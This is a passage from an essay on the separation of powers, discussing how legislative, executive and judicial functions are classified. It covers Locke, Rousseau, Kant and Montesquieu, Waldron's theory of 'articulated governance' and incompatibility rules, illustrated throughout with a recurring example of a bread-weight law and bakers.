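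The body test is the easiest to apply but the least useful. If everything the ministry does counts as executive, then the ministry keeps to its own function even when it fines bakers without a court, and by the same logic no institution can violate the separation of functions. Justice Stevens made a related point in 1986 when he compared a function to a chameleon, because it often takes on the character of the office that performs it.

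Magill finds the procedural test incomplete. Approval by both chambers and presentation to the president may be necessary to make a law, but they cannot be enough to make an act legislative. If they were, Congress could decide an individual's case by passing a statute about it.

The content test does better, but Magill argues that it draws an arbitrary line. If the energy commission executes the law when it refuses one applicant a licence, it is hard to see why it isn't also executing the law when it requires all applicants to report how their dams would affect fisheries. Executives settle important questions as well as technical ones, so importance doesn't separate legislation from execution either. A decision by prosecutors not to charge anyone who sends misleading time-share offers through the post is a significant policy choice, but most people would still call it execution.

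"Arbitrary" is too strong, because the difference between a general rule and a single decision matters to the people affected. They can learn a general rule in advance, and such a rule is harder to aim at one person. But Magill's example does show that generality alone cannot identify which acts only an assembly may perform.

### Formalism, functionalism and the "quasi" powers

American judges cannot avoid the problem, because their Constitution assigns legislative, executive and judicial power to three named institutions. *The Constitutional Principle of Separation of Powers* (Merrill, 1992) describes their two main approaches. Formalists treat separation as a set of rules to follow whatever the consequences. Under these rules, only the branch assigned a function may perform it, unless the text makes an exception, as it does for the president's veto. Merrill equates this position with Vile's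 pure doctrine plus written exceptions. Functionalists ask whether an arrangement serves the purposes of separation. They accept considerable overlap and object only if it threatens a branch's "core" function or upsets the balance among the branches.

The Court has used both the formal and the functional approach. On one day in 1986, it used the formal approach to strike down part of a budget law that gave an officer removable by Congress the power to specify spending cuts. That same day, it used the functional approach to let an agency decide the kind of claims that usually go to court. Four justices joined both majorities. Merrill found that the Court tended to be formal when Congress tried to exercise power without passing a law, and functional when Congress had passed a law rearranging the work of the other branches.

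Formalism and functionalism both depend on classifying government acts. Strict formalism would make it unconstitutional for any agency to write rules, enforce them and judge violations, so formalists tend to accept existing agencies as settled and apply their test only to new arrangements. Functionalists need to know what each branch's core functions are, and Magill complains that they leave these undefined. Merrill adds that such vague standards lead judges to defer to the other branches almost every time.

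The Court also tried intermediate labels for agencies. In 1935 it held that President Franklin Roosevelt could not freely dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. It described the commission's duties as "predominantly quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Courts then used these labels to protect members of other boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. But *Structural Indeterminacy and the Separation of Powers* points out that the "quasi" labels still classify by resemblance, because an agency's rules resemble statutes and its hearings resemble trials. Resemblance alone does not determine who may dismiss a commissioner. In June 2026 the Court overruled the 1935 decision, holding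 that the commission exercises executive power.

Wurman thinks some government functions are exclusive to one branch, but many others are open to several. Nineteenth-century judges accepted that a state's quarantine rule and a federal trade rule could cover the same bale of goods, though the rules came from different powers. Similarly, a court, an agency or Congress can settle a citizen's claim for money from the government. On this view, a regulation can look like a law and still be a proper use of executive power. This also weakens the objection's second premise, because an act can fit two classes without the classification having failed. But someone must still decide which functions are exclusive, which Wurman accepts is difficult.

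### Replacing the classification

Some scholars would give up sorting acts by function. Merrill would let Congress assign any function to any of the three branches, as long as it does not create a fourth. Every federal office would have to answer to one branch and obey that branch's constitutional limits. *Separation of Structures* proposes looking at how an institution is built as well as what it does. A single director concentrates power and so needs closer supervision, while a board of several members can deliberate and pool its expertise. The article traces this approach to Aristotle, who classified governments partly by how many people ruled.

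Both proposals could resolve cases that the three labels leave open, but neither can replace the ideal of separated functions. Under Merrill's rule, the ministry could write the bread rules, inspect the bakeries and try the bakers. A board of seven may reason better than a single commissioner, but that does not settle whether it should judge bakers under rules it wrote.

The historical evidence in *Structural Indeterminacy* suggests that American law has never settled on one theory. Some of the founding generation denied that the words "legislative" and "executive" implied distinct powers and required only that each branch follow its prescribed procedure. In the early twentieth century, courts held that agencies had to decide contract disputes that touched on regulated utility rates. The Supreme Court has recently held that agencies should have only limited authority over contract disputes,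 and the nature of the work cannot explain both positions.

Better definitions of the three functions would not resolve all of this disagreement. Huq (2018), in *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, finds that theorists also differ about what motivates officials, which sources of law count and how institutions change over time.

### Clear cases and the other ideals

Magill concedes that some acts are easy to classify. Congress legislates when it approves money for a road, and an official executes the law by issuing the payment. Classification becomes difficult when Congress tells the executive to design a whole network of roads, railways and air routes. But a distinction with a vague border can still have clear cases on either side. An assembly that convicts a named baker is a clear case, and so were the summary proceedings of the Long Parliament's committees. Magill answers that clear cases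 are of little help in contested ones. This is a serious problem for judges, who have to decide the contested cases, but it matters less to people designing a constitution, because the clear cases include some of the worst abuses.

The ideal also does not need a label for every act. Whether the regulation on weighing bread is legislation or execution, the ministry has made a rule, and one can usually tell whether it also decides if a baker has broken that rule. The appeal court falls short of the ideal because it makes its new rule and applies it in the same judgment, and an AI system that formed its rules while deciding cases would fall even shorter. This test does not help with pardons and alliances, because neither involves making a rule and judging whether someone has broken it. Powell took a similar approach in *Chadha*. Because reasonable people may disagree about the character of an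 act, he thought it more useful to ask whether the House, acting alone, had imposed a serious loss on one person, as the framers feared.

Even if the indeterminacy objection succeeded completely, it would count only against separation of functions. A constitution can ban people from belonging to two branches by using a list of offices, and can create a veto by naming its holder, without a theory of what legislation is. Carolan, in *Revitalising the social foundations of the separation of powers?*, notes that in theories of checks and balances, which power a person exercises matters less than whether there is adequate oversight. Dispersing power does not depend on the classification either. Magill argues that power in the United States is already widely dispersed among officials with different constituencies and incentives, whatever we call their work.

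Magill argues that nobody has defined the right balance among the branches or found a way to measure it, and that a branch is not a single actor with a single interest. These are good reasons to distrust claims that a reform has "upset the balance". But we can still identify individual checks, such as a president's power to veto a bill, without measuring how much power each branch holds.

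## The rule-of-law argument for separating rule-making from rule-application

An assembly that convicts a named baker combines rule-making with rule-application. Why this is wrong needs explaining, since the assembly may have the facts right and the baker may deserve his fine. Locke, who gave one of the earliest explanations, thought people were safer from oppressive laws if the law-makers had to live under those laws themselves. Rousseau and Kant argued that law-makers should attend to the general case, and that deciding about particular people draws them away from it. Both arguments appeal to the rule of law, the ideal that government should act on people through general rules, known in advance, that officials must also obey.

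### Locke's argument from self-exemption

In Locke's account of the origin of legislatures in the *Second Treatise of Government*, people at first trusted one good man to rule them and set no conditions. His successors were worse, and the people did not feel safe until they had placed law-making in "collective bodies of men", whose members had to obey the same laws as the poorest subject. After making the laws, the members separate and live under them, which puts "a new and near tie upon them" to legislate for the public good. Locke feared that if they also enforced the laws, they would exempt themselves and shape the laws and their enforcement to their private advantage.

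The argument has six steps:

1. Legislators want to avoid burdens on themselves and the people close to them.
2. Legislators who live under their own laws as ordinary subjects will bear the burden of any oppressive law they make.
3. So legislators who live under their own laws have a reason to make them fair.
4. People who control the enforcement of a law can exempt themselves from it, either by not bringing charges or by deciding cases in their own favour.
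5. So legislators who control enforcement no longer have the reason in step 3.
6. So this protection against oppressive laws requires that law-making and enforcement be in different hands.

Suppose several members of the assembly own bakeries. If they set the legal weight of a loaf so high that no baker who obeys it can make a profit, they lose money along with the other bakers. But if they also direct the inspectors, they can send inspectors only to their competitors' shops and profit from the law.

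Sadler complained that law-makers who also apply the law judge their own cause, which makes trials unfair. Locke was concerned instead with unfair laws, because control of enforcement changes which laws it is in the law-makers' interest to make. He also argued for separation on the practical ground that laws take little time to make but need constant enforcement. This explains why someone else must enforce them while the assembly is away, but not why the assembly should stay out of enforcement while it is sitting.

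### Where the premises fail

Waldron thinks the argument is important but the protection it describes is imperfect. Premise 1 is false for fanatics, who will accept the burden of an oppressive law for themselves and their families. For example, an assembly that thinks white bread is sinful will ban it and gladly go without it.

Premise 2 fails when a law applies only to other people. Waldron gives the example of laws that use categories such as race or gender, which make the legislator less likely to suffer. An assembly with no bakers can likewise be as harsh to bakers as it likes. Even a law that applies to everyone can have very unequal effects, since a fine that ruins a small shopkeeper may mean little to a rich legislator. This failure matters more than fanaticism because so many laws single out some group. Separate enforcement does nothing to correct it, since an honest court will apply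 the law on bakers as the assembly wrote it.

Locke saw that premise 2 depends on how long legislators serve. He had little fear of assemblies whose members return to ordinary life, but he thought a permanent assembly would come to see its interests as distinct from everyone else's and start taking people's property. Career legislators still pay taxes, so the premise applies to them too, but less strongly than to people who expect to return to ordinary work within months.

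Waldron stresses that the condition in step 6 is necessary but not sufficient. Legislators and ministers from the same party can do each other favours even if nobody holds two offices.

Thomas Hobbes, who opposed any division of sovereign power, offered a more general reason for doubt. He argued that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him was never subject to it, since "he is free, that can be free when he will". If so, legislators can escape their own laws without controlling enforcement. But repealing a law frees everyone, so legislators who abolish the weight rule to save their own bakeries also release their competitors. Hobbes's point is stronger if they can add a clause excusing members of the assembly. Locke's argument therefore also needs a rule he states separately, that laws must not vary in particular cases and must be the same for the favourite at court and the "country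 man at plough".

The constitution described in the *Second Treatise* does not fully satisfy the argument either. Locke allows a single person to hold the executive power and also share in legislation, as the English king did, and admits that such a person will be subordinate to the legislature only as far as he chooses. He also lets the legislature take back the execution of the laws from those it has entrusted with it, and lets the executive pardon offenders. These arrangements all give law-makers or their friends a way to escape the law. The king's case is less serious than it looks, because every law also needs the agreement of the two Houses, whose members will have to live under it. The protection can therefore survive some overlap, as long as a law needs the consent of people who do not control its enforcement.

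### The argument from generality

Jean-Jacques Rousseau explained in *The Social Contract* (1762) why a law should be general. When citizens vote on a rule for everyone, each knows that "everyone" includes himself, so self-interest leads him to judge fairly. They lose this common interest when they vote on what to do with one man, because the public is then a party to a dispute with him and unfit to judge it. Rousseau concluded that a decision about a particular person is an act of "magistracy", or administration, and not a law, even if the whole people votes for it. In his view, the people of Athens had acted as magistrates when they passed decrees to dismiss one ruler, honour another and punish a third.

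Locke and Rousseau both relied on law-makers being subject to what they decide. Locke thought that legislators who could exempt themselves would probably make bad laws, but Rousseau went further and thought that people who vote on a single person are not making law at all.

Rousseau also argued that law-makers who turn from the general view to particular objects let private interests into their thinking. An assembly that has just decided the fate of one notorious baker, for example, may write its next rule with him in mind. Rousseau considered this worse than a government that abuses the laws, because once the source of the laws is corrupt, reform becomes impossible. He held this view even though he accepted that whoever makes a law knows best how to interpret and execute it, which seems to favour uniting the two powers. The assembly knows, for instance, whether it meant the weight of a hot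 loaf or a cold one.

This is a claim about how people think, and one objection to it is that law-makers learn things from cases that they would otherwise miss. Legislators who have never heard a baker explain that bread loses weight as it cools may not think to specify when inspectors should weigh it. But they can learn this from witnesses and reports without deciding whether a particular baker must pay.

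Immanuel Kant adopted Rousseau's view that people do not wrong one another when all of them decide the same thing for all. He compared the three powers to the steps of a syllogism, in which the law is the major premise, the command that brings an action under the law is the minor premise, and the verdict is the conclusion. But an official who fines a baker under a general law acts against one person, and so imposes his own will on someone else. The baker remains subject only to rules common to everyone as long as the official must follow a law he cannot change; otherwise, the baker is subject to the official. Kant therefore defined despotism as "autonomous execution by the state of laws which it has itself decreed" (quoted in *Immanuel Kant on War and Peace*). He also distinguished a republic from a democracy, in which, as he understood it, the people would control all the branches.

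Even Kant made an exception for a hypothetical case in which a murder had so many accomplices that executing them all, as the law required, would leave the state almost without subjects. The sovereign could then act as judge and deport them instead. Kant admitted that public law did not authorise this, and justified it only because the state's collapse would end lawful government altogether.

### Bills of attainder

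A bill of attainder is a statute that punishes a named person, and Article I of the United States Constitution forbids such statutes. Suppose the assembly enacts that John Miller, baker, shall forfeit his shop, and a sheriff who has never sat in the assembly carries out the law. This is a hard case for Locke's argument because different people make and enforce the law, as step 6 requires, yet the legislators have no reason to be fair, since the statute applies only to Miller. Locke feared that legislators would exempt themselves through enforcement, but here the text of the law exempts them.

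The danger was familiar to the American founders. Waldron recounts that after the Revolution, state legislatures passed resolutions to put particular people out of business or confiscate their estates, which alarmed Madison, among others. The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 barred each branch from exercising the powers of the others so that the state would have "a government of laws, and not of men". But Carrington (2025), in *The Obscurity Which Reigns*, notes that state legislatures in this period often took over executive and judicial work regardless of what their constitutions allowed.

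Waldron argues that targeting an individual also harms others. A legislature exists so that representatives can discuss in general terms when, if ever, the state may close a business or seize an estate. If they debate only Miller, they never have that discussion. Miller may deserve to lose his shop, but the legislature has not settled what conduct justifies taking a baker's shop, so other bakers cannot tell whether they are at risk.

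A defender of attainder could reply that some wrongs are so unusual that no existing law covers them, and that elected representatives answer to the public in a way that judges do not. Rousseau's argument rebuts the second point, because the public is the wrong body to answer to when it is itself a party to the quarrel. The first point is a real drawback of the ban. The assembly can pass a general rule for the future, but someone who has already done a wrong that nobody foresaw may go unpunished. Supporters of the ban have to accept this in exchange for knowing that the assembly cannot single them out.

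The ban is also easy to evade. A law against "any baker with a green door on Mill Street" names nobody, though everyone knows it is aimed at Miller. *The Social Contract* allows a law to create classes of citizens and set the qualifications for membership, so this one passes Rousseau's formal test. But it defeats the purpose of the test, because the people voting for it know it will never apply to them. So whether a law is general enough depends partly on whom its makers could expect it to burden, which its wording may not reveal.

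### The circle in Montesquieu

Locke gave reasons for the doctrine, but Waldron complains that Montesquieu and Madison, whom Americans most associate with it, mostly just asserted that liberty depends on it. Montesquieu wrote that if the power of judging were joined to the legislative power, power over the citizens "would be arbitrary, for the judge would be the legislator". This reasoning is circular. Montesquieu objects to a legislator judging because the power would be arbitrary, but his only reason for calling it arbitrary is that the legislator would be judging.

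Madison quoted this passage and said that Montesquieu had explained some of his reasons more fully elsewhere, but did not say where. Madison himself called the union of powers "the very definition of tyranny", which gives no reason to anyone who doubts that it is tyrannical. Waldron, who accepts the doctrine, thinks this lack of argument explains why its defenders so often switch to arguments for checks or for dispersing power. He supplies the missing argument with his own theory of ordered stages.

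The charge is fair to Montesquieu's passage, but *The Royalists Defence* had already supplied the missing step by arguing that a judge who can also legislate can change the rule to suit the verdict, so no rule restrains him. This argument also fits Montesquieu's definition of political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from believing oneself safe. A baker cannot have that peace of mind if the magistrate may change the legal weight during the trial. Elsewhere in the book, Montesquieu came closer to giving his own reason when he observed that if a monarch acts as judge and lets an accused man go, nobody can tell whether the man has been acquitted or pardoned.

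Once the missing step is added, Montesquieu's argument is about judges who rewrite the law to use it against someone else, whereas Locke was chiefly worried about law-makers who exempt themselves from it.

### Functions and persons

Locke's argument requires both separate functions and separate persons. If officials decided each baker's case as they pleased, without a prior rule, the legislators would have no law to live under and so nothing to make them careful. But separate functions are not enough, because the twelve citizens who fill every office in the small town can pass a harsh rule knowing that they will apply it to themselves. Separate persons are not enough either, since each district bread board can excuse its own members even though the boards have no members in common.

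A partial separation of persons is enough to stop legislators from exempting themselves. If an independent court tried members of the assembly and their families, while the assembly tried everyone else, the legislators could no longer excuse themselves, and premise 4 would not apply to them. But they could still use trials to ruin their rivals, and they would have to give up enforcement altogether to prevent that. Neither danger is a reason to separate the inspector from the magistrate, since one independent official doing both jobs could hold the legislators to their own laws. Locke's argument therefore supports dividing government into two parts, and the third branch in Vile's pure doctrine needs some other defence.

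Rousseau's first argument, that a decision about one person is not a law, concerns only functions. It allows the same people to legislate in the morning and act as magistrates in the afternoon, as long as they do not confuse the two. People can sometimes manage this. Waldron cites the judges who sat without juries in Northern Ireland during the Troubles. A judge would formally direct himself on the law as he would have directed a jury, make separate findings of fact, and only then, if the verdict was guilty, pass sentence.

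Rousseau's second argument, that particular cases distort a law-maker's view, does call for different people to make and apply the law, but only if the distortion is hard to avoid. Rousseau would have little reason to object to someone who could judge a baker's case on Tuesday and set it aside when making law on Wednesday. Locke would still object if that person had a private interest in the law, such as owning a bakery.

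## Articulated governance: why the stages of power might matter

Locke feared that people who both make and apply the law will favour themselves, and Rousseau feared that particular cases will distort such people's view of the general good. Neither argument counts against an honest official who has no stake in a case and decides it correctly. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, illustrated justice at its quickest with a cadi, or Ottoman judge, who passes a baker's shop, finds the bread short of weight and has the baker hanged. Eighteenth-century European writers often used this kind of Turkish justice as an image of despotism, but Montesquieu reported that some of his contemporaries, tired of slow French courts, admired it.

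Waldron argues that sudden punishment is wrong even when the victim deserves it, so his objection would apply even if the cadi were right about the bread and imposed only a modest fine. He uses the story of Voltaire, who was thrashed by a nobleman's servants and sent to the Bastille for complaining. Even if Voltaire had deserved the thrashing, Waldron argues, it should have come only after a statute enacted long before, a hearing, and a formal decision about how and when to carry out the sentence.

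Waldron gives two reasons for separating functions. He argues that each function has its own integrity, which suffers when the concerns of another function intrude, and that government treats people with more respect when its power reaches them in ordered stages. He calls this "articulated" governance, meaning that it has distinct, connected parts.

### From a general policy to a baker's fine

Waldron counts ten parts in the process he describes, though he does not number them and thinks the exact count is unimportant. For the bread law, the parts are as follows.

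| Stage | In the bread case | What the baker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone proposes a kind of state action | Complaints about light loaves prompt a plan for fines | Nobody has singled him out |
| 2. Representatives debate it as general policy | The assembly discusses weights for all bakers | A chance to give his views before the rule exists |
| 3. They agree on clear wording and vote | They set the minimum at 800 grams | A rule he can understand |
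| 4. The government announces the rule to the public and to agencies | It publishes the law before the law takes effect | Notice |
| 5. People adjust to the rule | He buys new scales and uses more dough | Time to comply |
| 6. Agencies fit the rule into their work | The ministry trains inspectors and plans its visits | Inspection by a common method |
| 7. An agency brings a case | The ministry charges him over his 740-gram loaves | A definite accusation, which he can answer or settle |
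| 8. A court hears argument about the facts and the rule | He argues that the law means the weight of a hot loaf | A hearing |
| 9. The court decides | The magistrate finds against him | A decision based on the rule and the evidence |
| 10. Officials enforce the court's order | The ministry collects the fine | No penalty beyond what the court ordered |

Many of these stages match familiar requirements of the rule of law, such as clarity, publicity and due process. Waldron also values the way a new rule gradually becomes part of people's lives. Most bakers will never reach stage 7, because they will learn the rule and follow it. The law therefore treats them as people who can understand a requirement and plan for it, whereas the cadi's baker learns what was required of him only when he is punished.

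The sequence requires more than the separation of functions. Stage 5 is an interval in which the government waits, so it belongs to no branch. If the assembly passed the bread law on Monday, the inspector called on Tuesday and the magistrate imposed a fine on Wednesday, three bodies would have done separate jobs, but the baker would have had no time to change his loaves.

In another way the sequence is less strict than the pure doctrine, because it does not require an elected legislature to write every rule. Waldron allows an agency to make rules as long as it keeps that work as separate as possible from enforcing them and judging cases under them. So the ministry may issue its regulation on weighing bread, but the office that drafts it should not also send out the inspectors or hear the bakers' appeals.

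### Channelling power

At the end of the ten stages, a baker who sold underweight loaves pays his fine, as he would have paid the cadi. Waldron therefore describes the stages as channelling power rather than restricting it, though he grants that they make action harder by making it more complicated.

The stages of power differ from checks and balances. Suppose the assembly, the ministry and the court all sign an order to close John Miller's bakery. Each could have refused, so the order has passed three checks. But the assembly has made no general rule, the ministry has brought no charge and the court has held no hearing. Waldron's principle requires each institution to do its own kind of work, which for the assembly means not considering Miller's case.

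The stages stop government from punishing people under a secret rule or for something that was lawful when they did it, but they don't limit how harsh a general law may be. An assembly could set a ruinous weight for loaves and a savage penalty, announce both a year in advance, and give every baker a fair trial. This procedure would satisfy articulated governance, so articulated governance cannot be people's only protection from the state.

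Democratic approval does not excuse skipping a stage. Suppose a candidate promises to shut Miller's bakery and wins a free and fair election by a landslide. Waldron holds that the winner must still put the policy through the whole sequence. Although the election showed what voters wanted, bakers could not learn from it what conduct would get their shops closed, and Miller had no chance to answer the accusations against him.

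### The integrity of each function

Even if the stages come in the right order, one institution can do its part in the spirit of another. Courts provide the clearest examples. In Soviet "telephone justice", someone with political power rang the judge to influence the verdict. In *Liversidge v Anderson*, a 1942 British case about wartime detention, Lord Atkin complained in dissent that his fellow judges were "more executive minded than the executive". Waldron accepts that judges may sympathise with a government at war, but their job is to weigh its claims against liberty according to law.

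Judges can also take on too much of the legislature's work. If a court announces a new rule while deciding the baker's appeal, it judges him by a rule he could not have known when he baked the bread. He gets a hearing but no notice or time to adjust. Waldron thinks this difficulty may be unavoidable, but he does not think we should overlook it because it is familiar.

Members of a legislature risk losing sight of general rules. They do so openly when they punish a named person. A subtler case arises in parliamentary systems, where the ministers who run the executive also lead the majority in the assembly. Waldron objects when the government's need to get a particular thing done takes over the assembly's agenda, but not when ministers propose general policies for enactment.

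Waldron had defended legislatures more fully in *The Dignity of Legislation* (1999), which presents law-making by an assembly as a dignified way to govern and a respectable source of law. Members of a large assembly disagree about what is right, yet the country needs one rule. They argue in the open and then count every vote equally, so the result deserves some respect even from those who think it mistaken. This is a reason to protect the assembly's work even if its members are no wiser than a minister or a judge. But the argument rests on democracy, which articulated governance does not require, since an unelected office in the ministry could satisfy it.

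The integrity claim is weakest for the executive. Waldron offers two examples and admits that neither is perfect. Generals complain that nobody can hold hearings on a battlefield, and officials complain that long policy debates, which suit a legislature, make them less agile. These complaints may be justified, but they are about speed, and critics of Waldron's stages also appeal to speed.

Waldron thinks integrity matters because each function has to contribute something distinct to the sequence, not because each of the three branches separately demands respect. For example, the hearing at stage 8 is worth little to the baker if the ministry has already telephoned the magistrate about the case.

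### Separation in thought

One person who holds several powers can still exercise them separately. In Northern Ireland's Diplock courts, judges sat without juries but took the steps of a jury trial one at a time. A careless judge could have heard the evidence, decided that the defendant was a bad character and announced a prison term. Following the steps might lead to the same term, but the judge has to state what the law requires before deciding whether the defendant broke it, which makes it harder to adjust the law to fit the defendant. Waldron admits that the analogy is imperfect, because judge and jury both belong to the judicial function.

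His other example covers all the functions. Hobbes insisted that sovereign power is indivisible, but Waldron distinguishes two kinds of ruler who could hold it:

- One kind of ruler blurs his powers together because they are all his. He lashes out at people and barely notices any difference between finding facts, judging and punishing.
- The other kind also holds every power but uses each one distinctly. He enacts and publishes laws before he acts against anyone, and he sets up courts to apply them.

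Hobbes mostly had the second kind of ruler in mind. He wanted the sovereign to declare common rules publicly so that people would know what belonged to whom and have fewer quarrels. A baker would much rather live under this ruler, although neither ruler answers to anyone.

But Hobbes did not consistently keep the functions apart. In *De Cive* (1642) he argued that whoever holds the sword must also judge when to use it, because if one person judged and another executed, "nothing would be done". Waldron takes such lapses as a sign that separation in thought is hard to sustain. He concedes that such separation may not matter very much on its own, and that the constitutional tradition was wise to insist on separate institutions, offices and personnel.

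The concession is necessary because the baker cannot hold such a ruler to the sequence. If the sovereign skips the hearing, nobody else has the authority to insist on it. Separation in thought still explains part of what is wrong with the cadi, who has all the powers and does not think to distinguish them.

### Happiness and efficiency

Bentham complained that Montesquieu's account of the separation of powers did not refer to "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". A modern essay, *Libertarian Separation of Powers*, similarly argues that a constitutional structure has no value in itself and succeeds only if it produces goods such as liberty, rights or welfare.

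Much of Waldron's sequence can meet this test. Bakers who know the rule in advance can avoid the penalty and plan their business without fear, and a hearing catches some mistakes. Bentham's comment on the cadi shows why advance notice matters. He observed that hanging a baker as a warning to others amounts to "a sort of law" against light bread. The other bakers learn the rule only through the death of someone who had no chance to learn it.

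Disagreement remains about cases where the stages change nothing. Suppose a cadi never makes a mistake and is so predictable that every baker knows what he will do. A strict utilitarian would see no reason to hold a trial. Waldron's example of the deserved thrashing implies that the baker would still have a complaint, because the state had acted on him without hearing him. This judgment is plausible, but it rests on ideas about dignity and respect that a utilitarian need not accept. It also leaves open whether the stages are valuable in themselves.

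Barber's *Prelude to the Separation of Powers* (2001) gives an account closer to Bentham's. He argues that the core of every version of the doctrine is "the efficient allocation of function to form", which means giving each task to the kind of institution built to do it well. A large assembly can hear from bakers, millers and customers before it sets a weight, and a court that listens to two sides is better suited to deciding whether one baker broke the rule. Barber sets aside Waldron's stronger premises about the legitimacy of legislatures, without accepting or rejecting them.

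Efficiency explains much of what Waldron calls integrity, since telephone justice is bad largely because it stops a court from doing its job well. It also gives reformers the practical question of which body does a task better. But deciding who does each task does not settle the order or timing of the tasks. The best possible assembly and court could still apply a new rule to last month's bread. And if the ministry's scales became so accurate that hearings almost never changed the result, efficiency might favour abolishing the hearings, whereas Waldron would keep them.

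### Speed and emergencies

Waldron's sequence takes time that governments sometimes don't have. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), compare the American responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They argue that legislatures "come too late" to a crisis for two reasons. Before a crisis, legislators lack the information to plan for it and have little political motive to try. Once it begins, large assemblies with elaborate procedures cannot keep up with events.

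Officials therefore act first and stretch whatever old statutes they can find. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act to regulate banks. In 2008 officials in effect bought the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that authorised loans. The legislature then grants broad new powers, though usually somewhat narrower than the executive requested.

In *The Constitution in 2020*, Vermeule (2011) concluded more broadly from his work with Posner that Congress and the courts were marginal and that public opinion was the real restraint on presidents. He did not expect tyranny to follow, citing research that no democracy had become authoritarian once its income per person exceeded about $6,000 in 1995 dollars.

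Waldron replies that Posner and Vermeule are mainly attacking Madison's checks and balances, and he calls their criticism of them devastating. He concedes that articulated governance may be obsolete too. But he argues that even if modern states can no longer have it, people should know what they have lost, because the dangers of undifferentiated power remain. Carolan notes the mournful tone of this defence.

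Waldron could have conceded less. Public opinion restrains a president who angers millions of voters, but it does little for one unpopular baker. A country can hold free elections for decades and still fine people without a hearing, so the survival of rich democracies does not show that they treat their citizens properly.

Congress also played a larger part in 2008 than Vermeule's summary suggests. According to *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of Posner and Vermeule's book, Treasury secretary Henry Paulson knelt to plead with the Speaker of the House for legislation, because the central bank had reached the limits of its legal authority. The House rejected the first bill. The final act gave the Treasury some $700 billion to spend, but added oversight and released the money in instalments. Even in a panic, Congress legislated before the Treasury spent the money, although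 the act left the Treasury so much discretion that it was hardly a general rule.

For smaller emergencies, a legislature can authorise fast action in advance. A statute might let an inspector close a bakery at once if its flour is poisonous, but require a hearing within three days. Posner and Vermeule are right that legislatures often neglect such planning and that no statute can foresee every crisis. But most of what governments do, such as setting the weight of a loaf, is not a response to an emergency.

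### Stages on paper

A government can also follow the stages while defeating their purpose. Carolan objects that the traditional doctrine looks for power in formal legal steps and so overlooks party loyalty, administrative discretion and control over appointments. Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges, which removed 274 of them, and put a new National Judicial Office in charge of filling the vacancies. The European Commission successfully challenged the change in court as age discrimination, but the government kept its new judges and the Commission eventually declared Hungary in compliance.

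Waldron's integrity claim implies that the Hungarian retirement age was wrong, because a court whose members the government has picked cannot be relied on to do a court's work. To see the problem, an observer has to ask who chose the judges and why. Checking that the stages took place is not enough, because a retirement age is a general rule that a legislature can debate, publish and apply to everyone in a class.

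### Cooperation between the branches

Kavanagh agrees with Waldron that the branches have distinct roles but thinks they are also partners in a "joint enterprise of governing". Legislatures often use vague phrases such as "within a reasonable time" and rely on courts to work out what they mean. If the assembly requires inspectors to weigh bread within a reasonable time after baking, it deliberately leaves part of the rule for the magistrate to complete, so each has to think about the other's work to do its own.

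Kavanagh therefore holds that the branches owe one another comity, or mutual respect. Each must give the others leeway to do their own jobs and must sometimes actively support their decisions, for example by interpreting a statute in a way that respects the choices behind it. She keeps checks and balances but places them within this wider relationship. She developed the view at length in *The Collaborative Constitution* (2023). Gardbaum (2024), in *collaborative and abusive*, welcomed the book's emphasis on unwritten norms of cooperation and self-restraint as a corrective to Madison's model.

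Much of this is compatible with articulated governance, since Waldron also wants the functions to fit into a common scheme. The conflict is over how far support should go. The judges whom Lord Atkin criticised could have described their deference as comity. Kavanagh can reply that she requires courts to be independent of both the government and the parties. The magistrate can support the assembly by reading the bread law in light of its purpose, but owes the ministry no support when it claims that a particular baker broke that law.

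Kavanagh's tolerance of judges who also sat in the House of Lords depends on Waldron's idea of separation in thought. Waldron's concession makes relying on this idea risky, since an officeholder without the British conventions would have only self-discipline to keep the roles separate.

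## Separate persons: bans on holding two offices

Self-discipline matters less if the law stops one person from holding both offices. Constitutions usually separate persons through incompatibility rules, which are legal bans on holding two specified offices at once. Most early American incompatibility rules had the narrower purpose of stopping governments from buying legislators' votes with well-paid jobs.

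### Incompatibility and its neighbours

Suppose that Anna Reed sits in the assembly that passed the bread law. Four kinds of rule could restrict what else she does.

| Rule | In the bread case | How Reed can comply |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility | She may not be minister of trade while she sits in the assembly | Give up either office |
| Ineligibility | The assembly creates the post of chief inspector during her term, and she may not take it until the term ends | Wait |
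| Conflict of interest | If she becomes minister, she may not own a bakery | Sell the bakery |
| Recusal | If she becomes a magistrate, she may not try her own brother | Let another magistrate hear the case |

If Reed resigned her seat, the incompatibility rule would no longer apply to her but the ineligibility rule still would, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Incompatibility Clause* explains. The ineligibility rule stops legislators from creating a job, or raising its pay, and then resigning to take it. Recusal requires someone to decide in each case whether the judge is too close to it. An incompatibility rule needs no such inquiry, but it also bars people who would have behaved well in both offices.

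### The American clause and its gap

Article I, section 6, clause 2 of the United States Constitution contains an ineligibility rule and an incompatibility rule. The incompatibility rule bars anyone "holding any Office under the United States" from being a member of either house of Congress. It covers cabinet posts, judgeships and military commissions, whether or not they carry a salary. It does not cover state offices, so Charles Carroll could sit in the US Senate and the Maryland senate at the same time from 1789 to 1792. Nobody has tried to serve as senator and president at the same time, and scholars disagree about whether the rule would prevent it.

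Courts rarely enforce the clause. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that ordinary citizens could not sue to challenge members of Congress serving in the military reserves. But a challenge succeeded when such a member had power over the person who brought it. Senator Lindsey Graham, an Air Force reserve officer, sat on a military appeals panel that reviewed an airman's conviction. The airman objected, and a higher military court ruled that a member of Congress could not hold that judgeship and set the panel's proceedings aside.

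The clause does not stop one person from being both a judge and an executive official. Calabresi and Larsen's *One Person, One Office* (1994) found that the convention of 1787 received two proposals to ban this and debated neither. The delegates may have overlooked them, since each was part of a larger package. Calabresi and Larsen think it more likely that Americans did not yet see the courts as a fully separate branch. John Adams, for example, had classed the administration of justice as part of the executive. Some delegates also wanted to use judges' abilities outside court. James Wilson told Pennsylvania's ratifying convention that many states had no such ban and did not "limit the usefulness of their best men".

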